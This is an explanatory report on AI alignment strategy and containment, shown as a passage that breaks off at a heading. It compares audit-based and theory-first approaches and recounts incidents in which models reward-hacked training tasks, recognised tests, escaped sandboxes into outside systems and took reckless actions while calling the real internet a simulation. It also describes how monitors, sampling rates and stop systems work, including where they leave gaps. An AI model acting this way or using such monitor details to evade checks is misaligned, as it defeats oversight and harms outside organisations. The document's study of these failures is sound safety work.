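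Researchers disagree about how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Li and colleagues report that several groups have changed how models behave in safety tests by adjusting the internal signals associated with being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites contrary evidence from Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. Another group found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. So a model that often recognises tests has not necessarily faked its results.

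Selection pressure could teach a model to recognise audits, since a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will pass more of them. Anthropic has some evidence against this from training Mythos 5.1. It looked for cases where the model reasoned about a grader that its instructions had not mentioned. This happened in most of the long coding tasks at the start of RL, but the rate changed little during training. In tasks meant to teach alignment, the rate was about 5% at the end. However, reasoning about a grader is not quite the same as recognising an audit, and the high starting rate could have come from earlier training.

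### What the audits of 2026 caught and missed

The loop also worked in part during the training of Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's staff noticed that some computer-use tasks rewarded the model for guessing passwords. They built a test for this behaviour, and every released Claude model they tried guessed passwords every time. They then examined all the computer-use training tasks, found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible, and removed those tasks from future runs.

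Earlier checks had missed the problem partly because Anthropic had tested the tasks on older models, which were not capable enough to find the shortcuts. A check can therefore become less effective as models improve, even if nobody trains against it.

Anthropic diagnosed the cause, as Bowman's plan requires, but made the repair for later models and released the model that had trained on the faulty tasks. It had some reason to think the damage was limited, because Mythos 5.1 cheated successfully in about 0.06% of attempts at a large group of coding tasks, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier models. Still, if developers usually leave the repair to the next model, users get a model with a known fault.

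More seriously, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in four incidents, during cybersecurity tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic wrote in September that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. The most worrying incident involved Mythos 5. In June, Anthropic had judged that model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, but had also reported that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic therefore knew about this kind of behaviour before the September report, but had underestimated how severe it could be.

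The incidents do not quite refute Bowman's premise about detection. They did not cause unrecoverable harm, and when Anthropic later built a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. An ordinary behavioural test could therefore have revealed the problem, but Anthropic had never run one on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no legitimate solution. The model that failed was also well below Bowman's capability limit, since Anthropic judged even the later Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers.

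In this case, Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation, and Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue its task. A model that wrongly thinks it is in a test may be more willing to cause harm, so making tests more realistic is not enough to solve the problem. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written thoughts, would also have accepted that the harm was not real. In Anthropic's tests, monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour.

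Anthropic also failed to find a single root cause of the biased reasoning. It found that adding alignment tasks to RL reduced the behaviour, which may explain why newer models show less of it.

Monitoring was also slow. Anthropic did not identify one of the four incidents, from January 2026, until August, after its first search of about 141,000 records had missed it. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as severe. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), from October, describes further unwanted actions, some involving US government websites, that had minimal effects on the outside world.

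In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still rated the alignment risk of Fable 5, the company's most capable public model, as very low. By 1 September, the company had raised its assessment to low for the 5.1 models because of the incidents, which came to light outside its regular audits. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept that rating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists as a limitation of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

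Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviour in the incidents, and newer models do better on them. In the simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. Another test places models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gives them more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they can solve only by going outside the sandbox. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used forbidden files or passwords in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2, released in November, in 3.1%.

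Mythos 5.2 also wrote that it might be undergoing a test more often than any other recent Claude model did. Its lower rate of violations could therefore reflect better training or a learned ability to recognise such tests. Anthropic accepts that this suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. It also draws on interpretability research, outside testers and reviews of how its own staff use the model.

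## The case for theory first

Sam Bowman wants companies to audit and retrain their models partly because he does not expect a theory of alignment to arrive in time. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Technion in Israel, agrees that such a theory is a long way off. She concludes that, as far as possible, people should stop building more capable AI until one exists.

### Two procedures

At the end of 2023, Kosoy compared two ways of reaching aligned AI, which she calls conservative and incrementalist. She prefers the conservative approach. The incrementalist approach is roughly what the more safety-conscious AI companies present as their plan.

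| Stage | Conservative | Incrementalist |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | Stop as much of it as possible outside the programme | Find an advance by any means, including trial and error |
| Before testing | Develop a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that supports alignment methods with high confidence | Find a way to align the new design, preferably one that will also suit later designs |
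| Testing | Try out the theory in ways that carry little risk even if it is wrong | Check the system's alignment with experiments and interpretability tools |
| If a test fails | Go back to the theory | Look for another way to align the same design |
| If it passes | Run a slightly more ambitious test | Look for the next capability advance |

Both procedures should end with an AI defence system, which would stop people from building unaligned AI or disable it afterwards.

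Kosoy's procedure also advances through small tests. But while an incrementalist can start with a capable system and a promising way to align it, Kosoy wants researchers to first have good theoretical reasons to expect the method to work. She also wants them to design each test so that it does little harm if they are wrong. She would even have them leave until last the theoretical problems whose solutions are most useful for building stronger AI.

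The difference between the two approaches matters most when a test fails. Researchers following Kosoy's approach would have a mistaken theory and, at worst, a weak system, while those working incrementally would have a powerful system they do not know how to align and a staff who know how to build another. Kosoy compares the incremental approach to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give a pathogen new abilities to study it.

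Her version of incrementalism leaves out containment, which makes it weaker than the strategy Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic describe. A company can keep a new system in a sandbox while looking for a way to align it, but the sandbox does not stop knowledge of how to build the system from spreading.

Kosoy thinks a competent civilisation would obviously take the conservative path, because no other path leads to a good long-term future without unnecessary risk. She admits that this is only suggestive evidence about what our own civilisation should do. Her plan fails if other people build dangerous AI before the theory is ready, and she says researchers still have a long way to go on it.

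### Leaks, measurement and sudden advances

Kosoy separates flaws in the incrementalist plan, which would remain if companies carried it out perfectly, from flaws in what companies actually do.

She worries first that knowledge will leak. Suppose a company discovers a better way to train AI and needs a year to align the result. If the method leaks after three months, careless developers have nine months to add their own advances to it before anyone can align even the original system. The plan therefore needs either secrecy for the whole cycle or a government that can restrain everyone else, and both are hard to arrange. Companies share many technical details, she writes, employees move to competitors, and nondisclosure agreements are hard to enforce. She doubts that the companies' security comes close to that of military bodies that handle classified information.

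Theoretical results can leak too, but Kosoy argues that only some of them help anyone build stronger AI, and that turning them into a working system takes further effort. So if regulation fails, theory does less harm than trial and error. That seems right, but unfinished theory may also do little good. An incomplete proof about agents may not protect anyone, whereas a partly tested monitor still catches some failures.

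Her second objection is that the incrementalist plan needs a definition of "aligned" that developers can check. One possible definition is that a system is aligned if it follows its designers' intentions closely enough to sell. By that measure, alignment could collapse suddenly even if capability grew smoothly. Kosoy imagines AI systems that cooperate because humans can still stop them, gradually take over the economy, and turn on people once nobody can stop them.

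Better measurement would require interpretability tools that can find any unintended motive in a system's reasoning, and developers would need them before finishing the first cycle. But to know that such a tool works, developers would need a theory or another reliable measure of alignment, and with either, they would hardly need the tool. Testing the tool on deliberately misaligned models, as Bowman recommends for audits, only partly solves this problem.

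Kosoy wrote in 2023 that, in practice, companies used only the commercial test. They had no general solution for jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), but they kept increasing capability anyway, so in her view they were not following the incrementalist procedure. Her description of their tests is now out of date, since Anthropic's audits look for much more than whether a product will sell. Her complaint that companies continue after a failed test still seems to apply, since Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 despite its faulty training tasks.

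Finally, Kosoy expects progress to be uneven. A new design could make existing alignment methods useless, leaving developers stuck for a dangerously long time while the design leaks. A sudden gain in ability could also open a gap between the strongest AI and the strongest AI that anyone can align. If the gap were wide enough, the unaligned AI could overpower everyone else. Here she does not distinguish between the plan and how companies carry it out, because they had defended the plan for only a few years and had met few large surprises in that time.

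Shah and colleagues instead expect roughly continuous progress. They rely on the past record, which is reasonable evidence about the next model built the same way but much weaker evidence about a new kind of design.

### Problems that testing does not reveal

The alignment researcher John Wentworth takes the argument further in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and try again. If that works for AI, he reasons, humanity probably survives, because people can fix the problems they see. He concludes that researchers who want to reduce the danger should concentrate on the cases where this approach fails.

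This argument about where extra effort helps has a gap, because iteration only works if developers do it properly. A fault that they could have found and fixed can still cause a disaster if nobody runs the test or acts on the result. Wentworth also does not estimate how often iteration will fail or show that theory would succeed in those cases.

His examples are more persuasive. In one, an inventor a few years from now asks an AI model to design a cheap fusion generator that will fit in a garage. The design works, the inventor puts the plans online, and the world gets clean power. The inventor never asked whether someone could easily turn the generator into a bomb. The model would have answered yes, but nothing prompted it to mention this.

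Suppose the inventor had followed the incremental strategy, running one generator on a test bench for a month, then powering one house, then a street, then a town. At each stage, an engineer would have checked for overheating, leaks and faulty wiring. The generator would have passed every time, because the danger is that someone could misuse the design, and none of these tests involves anyone trying to do so. The inventor would then have published the plans, an irreversible step, after tests that showed no sign of the danger. More stages would have helped only if the delay had given somebody time to ask how the design could be misused.

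A red team that included a weapons expert would probably have seen the problem. Wentworth replies that people may not know enough to choose the right expert or understand the warning. He imagines a medieval lord watching an enemy prepare gunpowder. Two AI advisers disagree about whether the powder will explode, and the lord does not know enough chemistry to tell which is right. He could test the powder, but only by following instructions he does not understand from an adviser he cannot trust.

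Another difficulty is that some harms take a long time to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its worst effects on people took decades to emerge, and no short laboratory trial would have revealed them. If each safety step had to last ten years to expose such harms, ten steps would take a century.

Wentworth also criticises training that rewards a model for answers people approve of. He compares it to paying programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers can earn the money by hiding errors, and selecting models by their results on alignment audits can likewise favour models that hide problems.

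In the fusion example, an AI aligned with the inventor's goals would have mentioned the bomb without being asked. The example is therefore a good argument that alignment matters and that testing the product is not enough, but it does not settle whether people will reach alignment through theory or experiment.

### Theory also lacks feedback

Theorists who study superintelligent agents have never observed one. Like experimenters, they can reason only from humans, animals and weaker AI, and both groups have to hope that their conclusions will hold for much more capable systems.

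Newton's law of gravity predicted the motion of the planets very well, except for a slight shift in Mercury's orbit. Some astronomers proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, but explaining the shift required general relativity, a new theory of space and time. Astronomers knew that something was missing only because they could observe Mercury. Theorists of superintelligence have no comparable observations to reveal gaps in their theories, and may not get any until a mistake is dangerous.

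Kosoy's tests would provide some observations, but only of systems weak enough to test safely. A good theory offers much more guidance for extrapolating from these observations than a list of passed tests does, because it specifies which conditions a result depends on. Researchers can then ask whether a stronger system would still meet those conditions.

One proposed remedy is to train each AI system to be only slightly more powerful than the last, ideally only after developers have shown that the current one is aligned and understand why. They would build formal models to predict what a new capability will do, and test those models against earlier systems. They would also prepare strong defences against the failures they missed, and wait as long as necessary between steps. On this view, people can influence whether they face a case where iteration fails, whereas Wentworth treats such cases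 almost as a fixed feature of the world. They could make alignment more like high-stakes engineering than a single irreversible attempt.

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's alignment team, makes a related distinction in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that having to get alignment right on the first critical attempt is different from being unable to learn from earlier experiments and failures. A surgeon's first operation on a patient also has to succeed, but she will have practised many parts of it. The more closely the practice resembles the operation, the more it helps. Kosoy's *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* is mostly critical of Christiano, though she says she is very uncertain on many points.

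Others doubt theory because of its record in AI. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an opinion piece, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning came from experiments, often with crude tricks, and that progress on alignment probably will too. That prediction is fair for methods that improve measurable behaviour, but less convincing for a failure that appears only once, because researchers won't have repeated trials to learn from.

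Cryptography is a more encouraging example for theorists. Cryptographers turned the vague idea of "security" into exact definitions and found systems that met them. This took decades, though, and people deployed insecure systems in the meantime.

Some people doubt that a mathematical theory of agents is possible at all. Kosoy answers that a competent civilisation would at least make a serious attempt before trying something else. This is a good reason to fund the attempt, but a weaker reason to make everyone wait for a theory that may never be found.

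### What the theorists have produced

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has the longest record. According to its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI began in 2000 aiming to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because its founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it focused on agent foundations.

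The *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* includes several results from this work. "Logical Induction" (2016) gives a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. "Functional Decision Theory" (2017) describes rational choice for agents whose decisions others can predict. "Embedded Agency" (2019) describes the problems an agent faces when it is part of the world it reasons about, and "Cartesian Frames" (2021) offers a formal way to draw the line between agent and world. These results made vague questions more exact, but none is a method a company could use to align a model.

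In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme that involved much more engineering. Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote in December 2020 that this programme had "largely failed". He was describing the newer, more practical work, though people sometimes treat his verdict as MIRI's judgement on agent foundations. MIRI kept supporting agent foundations on a smaller scale, without trying to expand the team.

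In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication higher priorities than research. By December 2024 it was writing that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster" (MIRI, 2024). From 2019 to 2023 it had spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year on all its activities.

MIRI has given up on finishing the theory in time. This is strong evidence against expecting a theory soon, since it comes from people who had good reason to hope for one. But MIRI's pessimism is not support for the incremental strategy. MIRI now puts most of its effort into getting more time, and wants an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better. That halt resembles the opening stage of Kosoy's procedure.

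Some people close to the organisation disagreed. A staff member added a note to the January update saying that research was MIRI's greater long-term strength. A commenter argued that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to the problem, many of them with similar assumptions, and that conceptual breakthroughs often come suddenly. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it. Progress on alignment may well come the same way, but nobody can plan when such a breakthrough will happen.

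### Kosoy's results since 2023

Kosoy's own programme, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, treats alignment as a problem in the mathematics of learning. Her 2023 overview describes a hypothetical method, Physicalist Superimitation, by which an AI system would learn a user's values and act on them. The method is not yet detailed enough to build.

Much of the work since then deals with an earlier obstacle. Most guarantees in learning theory assume the truth is among the hypotheses the learner considers. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes the other's strategy is in a set H. The strategy that does well against everything in H may lie outside H. If Alice adopts it, Bob's assumption about her is false, and his guarantee no longer applies. An AI system among humans and other AI systems faces the same problem, because it cannot hold an exact model of things as complex as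 itself.

Kosoy's answer is to let a hypothesis only partly describe the world. The idea comes from infra-Bayesianism, a framework she and her colleague Alexander Appel introduced in 2020. When there are no good grounds for assigning probabilities, its rule is to choose the action with the best guaranteed result. Her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), applies the framework to bandit problems, in which a learner picks one option in each round and sees only that option's outcome.

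Suppose a delivery company picks one of two routes each day. Route A makes £600 a day on average. Route B averages anything from £400 to £1,000, and conditions can move its average within that range from day to day. The company starts without knowing these figures. If it knew them, it could guarantee £600 a day by always choosing A. In general, the guaranteed value and the regret after T rounds are

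V* = the maximum over options x of the minimum expected reward that the true hypothesis allows for x,

R(T) = T × V* − the expected total reward.

If the company expects to earn £57,000 over 100 days while it learns, its regret is £60,000 − £57,000, or £3,000. The standard is deliberately modest. If route B averages £1,000 a day, a company that sticks to route A has no regret by this measure, even though it has missed out on £40,000.

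*On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives an efficient learner for one family of these problems, in which the options and outcomes each fill a ball and linear equations describe the hypotheses. The learner keeps an estimate of which average outcomes are possible. At first the estimate leaves many of them out, which makes options look better than they are. The learner tries the option with the best apparent guarantee and enlarges the estimate when the results fall too far outside it. The number of these corrections grows at most roughly in proportion to the logarithm of T.

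Its regret grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds. Ignoring logarithms and problem-dependent factors, the average regret per round after a million rounds is about 1 part in 1,000. For an earlier version, whose regret grew as T^(2/3), it would be about 1 part in 100.

Kosoy and Pathak also show how narrow the result is. If the outcomes form a simplex, such as all the ways to divide a total among several categories, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast method can solve every case unless a widely held belief in computer science is wrong. Other small changes also make the problem NP-hard, and in most of these cases finding the best option is hard even when the learner knows the true hypothesis. The two researchers accurately call their work "a small step" towards the learners that alignment may need. Real environments will rarely have the shape their method requires, though hardness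 in the worst case does not rule out good approximate methods.

Practical tests are also at an early stage. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) presents what it calls the first working infra-Bayesian RL agent, six years after the framework appeared. The agent handles simple problems with few possible outcomes and no changing situation to track. In an environment with unknown probabilities, its worst-case regret was lower than that of standard agents. But it was designed to maximise its worst-case performance, so this result mainly confirms that the implementation works.

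Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) extends the guarantees to a wider class of problems, including reinforcement learning in environments small enough that every situation can be listed, but it does not provide a fast algorithm.

Progress has been slow partly because the effort is small. In her undated funding appeal, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy described her laboratory as two people who had spent about $400,000 in the previous year. She asked for money to hire a third person, and the appeal raised nothing, although Vinayak Pathak has since joined. MIRI had a much larger budget and did not produce a usable theory either, so money is probably not the only constraint.

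AI may speed up this work. Kosoy and Pathak proved the T^(2/3) result mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T. This complicates the case for the conservative procedure, under which companies would have been asked to stop before they built such a model. It also somewhat supports the incrementalists' hope that early AI systems will help align later ones, at least where people can check a proof.

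### What smaller steps can fix

Whether small steps reveal a misaligned system depends on how likely escape must be before it makes an attempt. Suppose a system behaves well until it estimates that its chance of escaping human control is at least q, and suppose each new version raises that chance by s. If its estimates are accurate, its first attempt will have a chance of success between q and q + s.

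| | Steps of 1 percentage point | Steps of 50 percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Impatient system, q = 5% | First attempt succeeds about 5% of the time | About 50% |
| Patient system, q = 90% | About 90% | About 100% |

An impatient system, perhaps one that expects its developers to replace it soon, will probably fail where they can see it. In that case, small steps make a great difference. A patient system gives developers almost nothing to learn from until it is likely to succeed, so Kosoy's worry about measurement still applies in its most serious form. Containment can help by keeping the chance of success below q, but only if containment improves as fast as the system does.

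Smaller steps are a better answer to uneven progress, but developers choose how much computing power to add without knowing how much more capable the new model will be until they have trained it. They can still keep its access fixed while they measure its capabilities, so that an unexpectedly large gain does not also bring a large increase in access.

Leaks remain a problem whatever the size of the steps. A smaller advance gives a careless competitor less to copy, but the competitor can combine several small advances, and slow progress gives everyone more time to do so. Both Kosoy and those who want smaller steps accept that their plans can work only if competition between laboratories eases.

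Small steps also do little to address questions that nobody thinks to ask, unless the harm appears on a small scale and soon enough for people to notice. Requiring developers to understand why the current model is aligned would help more, because an explanation can expose a danger that no test has triggered. But this would also bring back much of the theory that the incremental strategy was meant to avoid. Bowman's plan requires only a quick, approximate diagnosis when an audit fails, so a company could follow it through many generations of models without ever gaining that understanding.

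## OpenAI's training pauses and offline environment in 2026

OpenAI trains its models without the kind of theory Kosoy asks for. Because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, it depends heavily on containment during training. In July 2026, AI agents OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. Other developers, including Anthropic and Google, disclosed comparable failures, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. Over the following months, OpenAI rebuilt its containment and paused training twice. Unlike NIH, it had to take away access it had already given.

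### From the July incident to the October restart

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for caution. On 7 August the company had concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing dangerous capabilities.

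On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while engineers strengthened the research environments and extended the monitoring. Its largest planned frontier RL run was still on hold. Meanwhile, researchers did smaller training runs and tests to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. This is a simple form of the incremental strategy, since a problem in a small run should do less damage than the same problem in a large one. But OpenAI did not publish what result would end the hold, so outsiders could not judge whether the small runs had gone well enough.

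Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that on 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access and consulted an outside chatbot, which its task did not permit. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run then continued for about two and a half hours. Staff had expected it to stop automatically, and there was confusion when it did not.

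OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. By its account, the pause began on 20 September and lasted 11 days. An Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News dates the decision to 25 September, hours after the company disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Both accounts could be right if OpenAI stopped the affected run first and the others later. In that case, most frontier training stopped for less than a week.

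The company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again as AI developed. It restarted RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. On 23 October it announced that it was training all its frontier models without live internet access.

According to OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the September model escaped from an offline environment. The offline environment OpenAI announced in October was therefore a stronger version of one that had already failed once, although some news reports presented it as a response to the September incident.

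### How the offline environment works

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists several barriers around models in training as part of the company's defence in depth. A model works in a sandbox that gives it only the privileges its task requires. The sandbox runs inside a virtual machine, and a network perimeter blocks internet access for the whole cluster of connected computers used for training.

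When the model requests a web page, it gets a copy that OpenAI saved earlier. It can still use a browser, operate a computer and write code, but it cannot reach the original site. It can communicate with other agents only if OpenAI has authorised them to take part.

According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI first defines which resources an agent may use, then builds the surrounding systems to enforce that limit even against sustained and sophisticated attempts to bypass it. This is a stricter standard than most software has to meet, because a billing program with a bug may damage the wrong file but will not try to bypass the rule that stopped it.

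The rules OpenAI announced in August also require that no single compromised job or supporting service be enough to give a model unauthorised internet access. Engineers reduced standing privileges, which are permissions that stay in force even when a job doesn't need them. They also removed potentially vulnerable shared services. These can connect experiments that should be separate, a problem Babcock and colleagues wanted containers to prevent. After the September incident, OpenAI added blocks in two independent layers, either of which would have stopped it.

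The environment is offline only in the sense that its models are supposed to have no route to the internet. OpenAI has not physically disconnected its data centres, and Exame notes that they keep the connections they need to operate. The separation therefore depends on software and network settings, which engineers have to keep correct as the research changes.

Before restarting in October, OpenAI had teams of agents, powered by its most cyber-capable models, search the environment for weaknesses. Researchers gave them source code and hints, much as Shah and colleagues recommend for red teams. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it used to strengthen its defences. It also says they found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or whose use the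 monitors would detect, so the claim depends partly on the monitors.

The company has reserved computing power to keep running such tests, and it accepts that future models may find other gaps.

### What a model can learn from a saved web

OpenAI acknowledges that live internet access is useful for teaching models to browse, but says they can learn to browse, search and use applications offline. It also says they do not need the live web for training or for "most evaluation". Some tests presumably do need it, so the company will have to do without them or find another way to run them safely.

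How much a model loses by training on saved web pages depends on the task. For example, a model learning to plan a train journey could learn about as well from saved pages as from the live web how to choose search terms, compare two timetables, notice that one is out of date and find the conditions attached to a cheap fare. A saved copy may even be better for research, because the pages stay the same. If researchers give two versions of the model the same task a month apart, a change in the real timetable cannot affect the comparison.

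Buying the ticket is harder to teach because a saved page can't hold a seat for ten minutes, reject an expired card or sign out a customer who takes too long, as a real booking site does. Engineers would have to build a working imitation of the site and decide in advance how it responds. According to UNN's *OpenAI will no longer train its AI models on the open internet* (2026), OpenAI uses simulated versions of the internet alongside saved pages. But an imitation contains only the difficulties its builders thought of, and a model trained on it won't encounter current news or a customer service agent who misunderstands the question.

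These limits are likely but have not been measured. UNN, citing the technology site TechCrunch, reports that it is still unknown how well the approach works compared with training on the open internet.

The saved web also limits what OpenAI can learn about the model. Good behavior where the model can't affect anyone doesn't show how it will treat real people's systems. The model may also notice that no page is newer than a certain date and conclude that it is in training. Cannell's simulated worlds had the same conflict between realism and isolation, but his agents were supposed to know nothing about the outside world, while OpenAI's models already know about it.

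A more serious side effect could be that a model which has only used an imitation web keeps treating websites as imitations after it gains access to real ones. This is conjecture, but Anthropic's Mythos 5 did cause harm while describing the real internet as a simulation. OpenAI could test for this by checking whether a model becomes more careful when it has good evidence that a site is real.

OpenAI intends to withhold live web access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but Engadget points out that it has not said what those improvements would be. Restoring access will be a safety step in the strict sense only if the company specifies how it will test the safeguards before it sees the results.

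### What the new containment costs

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, which in RL includes all the model's attempts at its tasks. A company with 1,000 processors for both could use about 833 for the model and 167 for the monitors, so the model would make about a sixth fewer attempts in the same time than without monitoring.

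The overhead on a whole training run is smaller, because the 20% applies only to the model's attempts, and RL also uses computing power to update the model afterward. If, for illustration, the attempts took 60% of a run's computing power, monitoring would add 12% to the total. OpenAI says the actual overhead varies substantially from job to job.

The other costs have no published figures. OpenAI writes that the new security standards took substantial engineering work and brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting for engineers to move them into environments that met the standards. Safety and alignment research went first. This order makes sense because delaying that research would have delayed some of the evidence OpenAI needed to go ahead with its largest run. As in recombinant DNA research, the general pause was short,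 but some of the work under the strictest rules waited longer.

Red-teaming is a further expense. Business Standard reports that OpenAI used a vast amount of computing power to have AI agents search for weaknesses, and the company now does this continuously. In November, OpenAI said that its stronger requirements slow the release of new models, one of which it has held back. A competitor that skipped all these measures would therefore save considerably more than the estimate for monitoring alone.

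### Whether to disconnect completely

The offline environment still has some connections to the outside, which could be removed by air-gapping it, or physically separating it from the internet. According to UNN, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune in October that air-gapping would practically require research teams to move into data centres in Iowa or elsewhere. He considered this an enormous burden, especially for a company that took it on alone, and was not sure that the added security would justify it.

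Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit that develops standards for controlling AI. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, he compares failures of this kind to a new aircraft that crashes during a test flight and hits people who never boarded it.

An OpenAI security engineer who posts anonymously says even ordinary isolation is difficult because training runs need many tools and other resources, and thousands of researchers constantly create, change and test environments. Adding a new tool can open a gap in a boundary that was sound a few days earlier. The engineer still considers the problem tractable, according to *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* (2026).

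Adler's objection applies to air-gapping, not to the environment OpenAI has built. That environment avoids much of the burden he describes because researchers can presumably still work from their offices, but it leaves connections that OpenAI has to defend against each new model.

An air gap may be worth more than Adler thinks, depending on the harm it is meant to prevent. It would do much to protect outside organisations such as Hugging Face, but little to prevent sabotage inside the company. Transformer describes how a model that helps write research code could alter some numbers or hide an inconvenient result, neither of which would require internet access. Part of Adler's objection would also weaken if every leading company had to disconnect, because none would fall behind the others, although disconnecting would still burden them all.

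### Relying on more than the sandbox

In November OpenAI concluded from the July breach that "sandboxing alone" is not enough for its most capable models. The July and September incidents support this. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes* (2026) reports that in July the company was not running its monitors for misaligned behaviour on the evaluations where the incident began. By September it had strengthened its isolation, and a model still got out, but the monitors detected it quickly. This second failure, after two months of repairs, makes it harder to believe that the next sandbox will be enough by itself, whereas the first might have meant only that the sandbox was badly built.

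OpenAI combines sandboxing with monitoring, alignment training and controls on the systems around the model, and its reliance on each changes as a model moves from research to use. During training, when staff know least about the model's alignment, they depend mostly on sandboxing and monitoring. Once employees use the model in their work, they can give it more access to the internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The sandbox then restricts the model less, so alignment and the other controls have to prevent more of the harm. OpenAI requires a safety review before each stage, but much of the evidence about alignment comes from research environments where the model could affect very little.

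The monitoring works in stages so that the company doesn't have to examine everything closely. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to an AI reviewer, which reads the recent conversation, the model's written reasoning and its tool use. If the reviewer also flags the activity, an investigating agent can read the whole history. For sensitive jobs, another automated investigation compares that history with network records to decide whether to alert a person.

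OpenAI is still studying whether the classifiers can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the traffic the classifiers don't flag. This sample is much better at finding repeated behavior than single actions. If the classifiers miss an unwanted action that occurs once, the reviewer has only a 5% chance of seeing it, even if it is severe. If the action occurs in 50 separately sampled pieces of traffic, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

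The two and a half hours in September also showed that noticing a problem is not enough to stop it. In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that can halt any research job. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job has an identity number, which it sends to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, whenever it needs model output. The engine then checks with Control Room that the job may continue. If OpenAI has ordered a stop, the engine stops providing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, the engine rejects every request.

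This is a sound design because the stop no longer depends on the code of each research job, which many different people write and often change. But the 35 seconds begin only after a person or an automated monitor decides to stop the job. Under the rules OpenAI described in August, it aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detected a problem, and staff then had another 30 minutes to check whether it was a false alarm. Up to an hour could therefore pass before the 35 seconds started. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, in The Indian Express, describes OpenAI's later guidelines, which recommend an alert system that pauses the run automatically. That would shorten the delay, but it would also interrupt more harmless work.

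The layers may also be less independent than they look. OpenAI expects AI models to soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If the model in training and the models guarding it share a blind spot, several layers could fail together.

### What outsiders have checked

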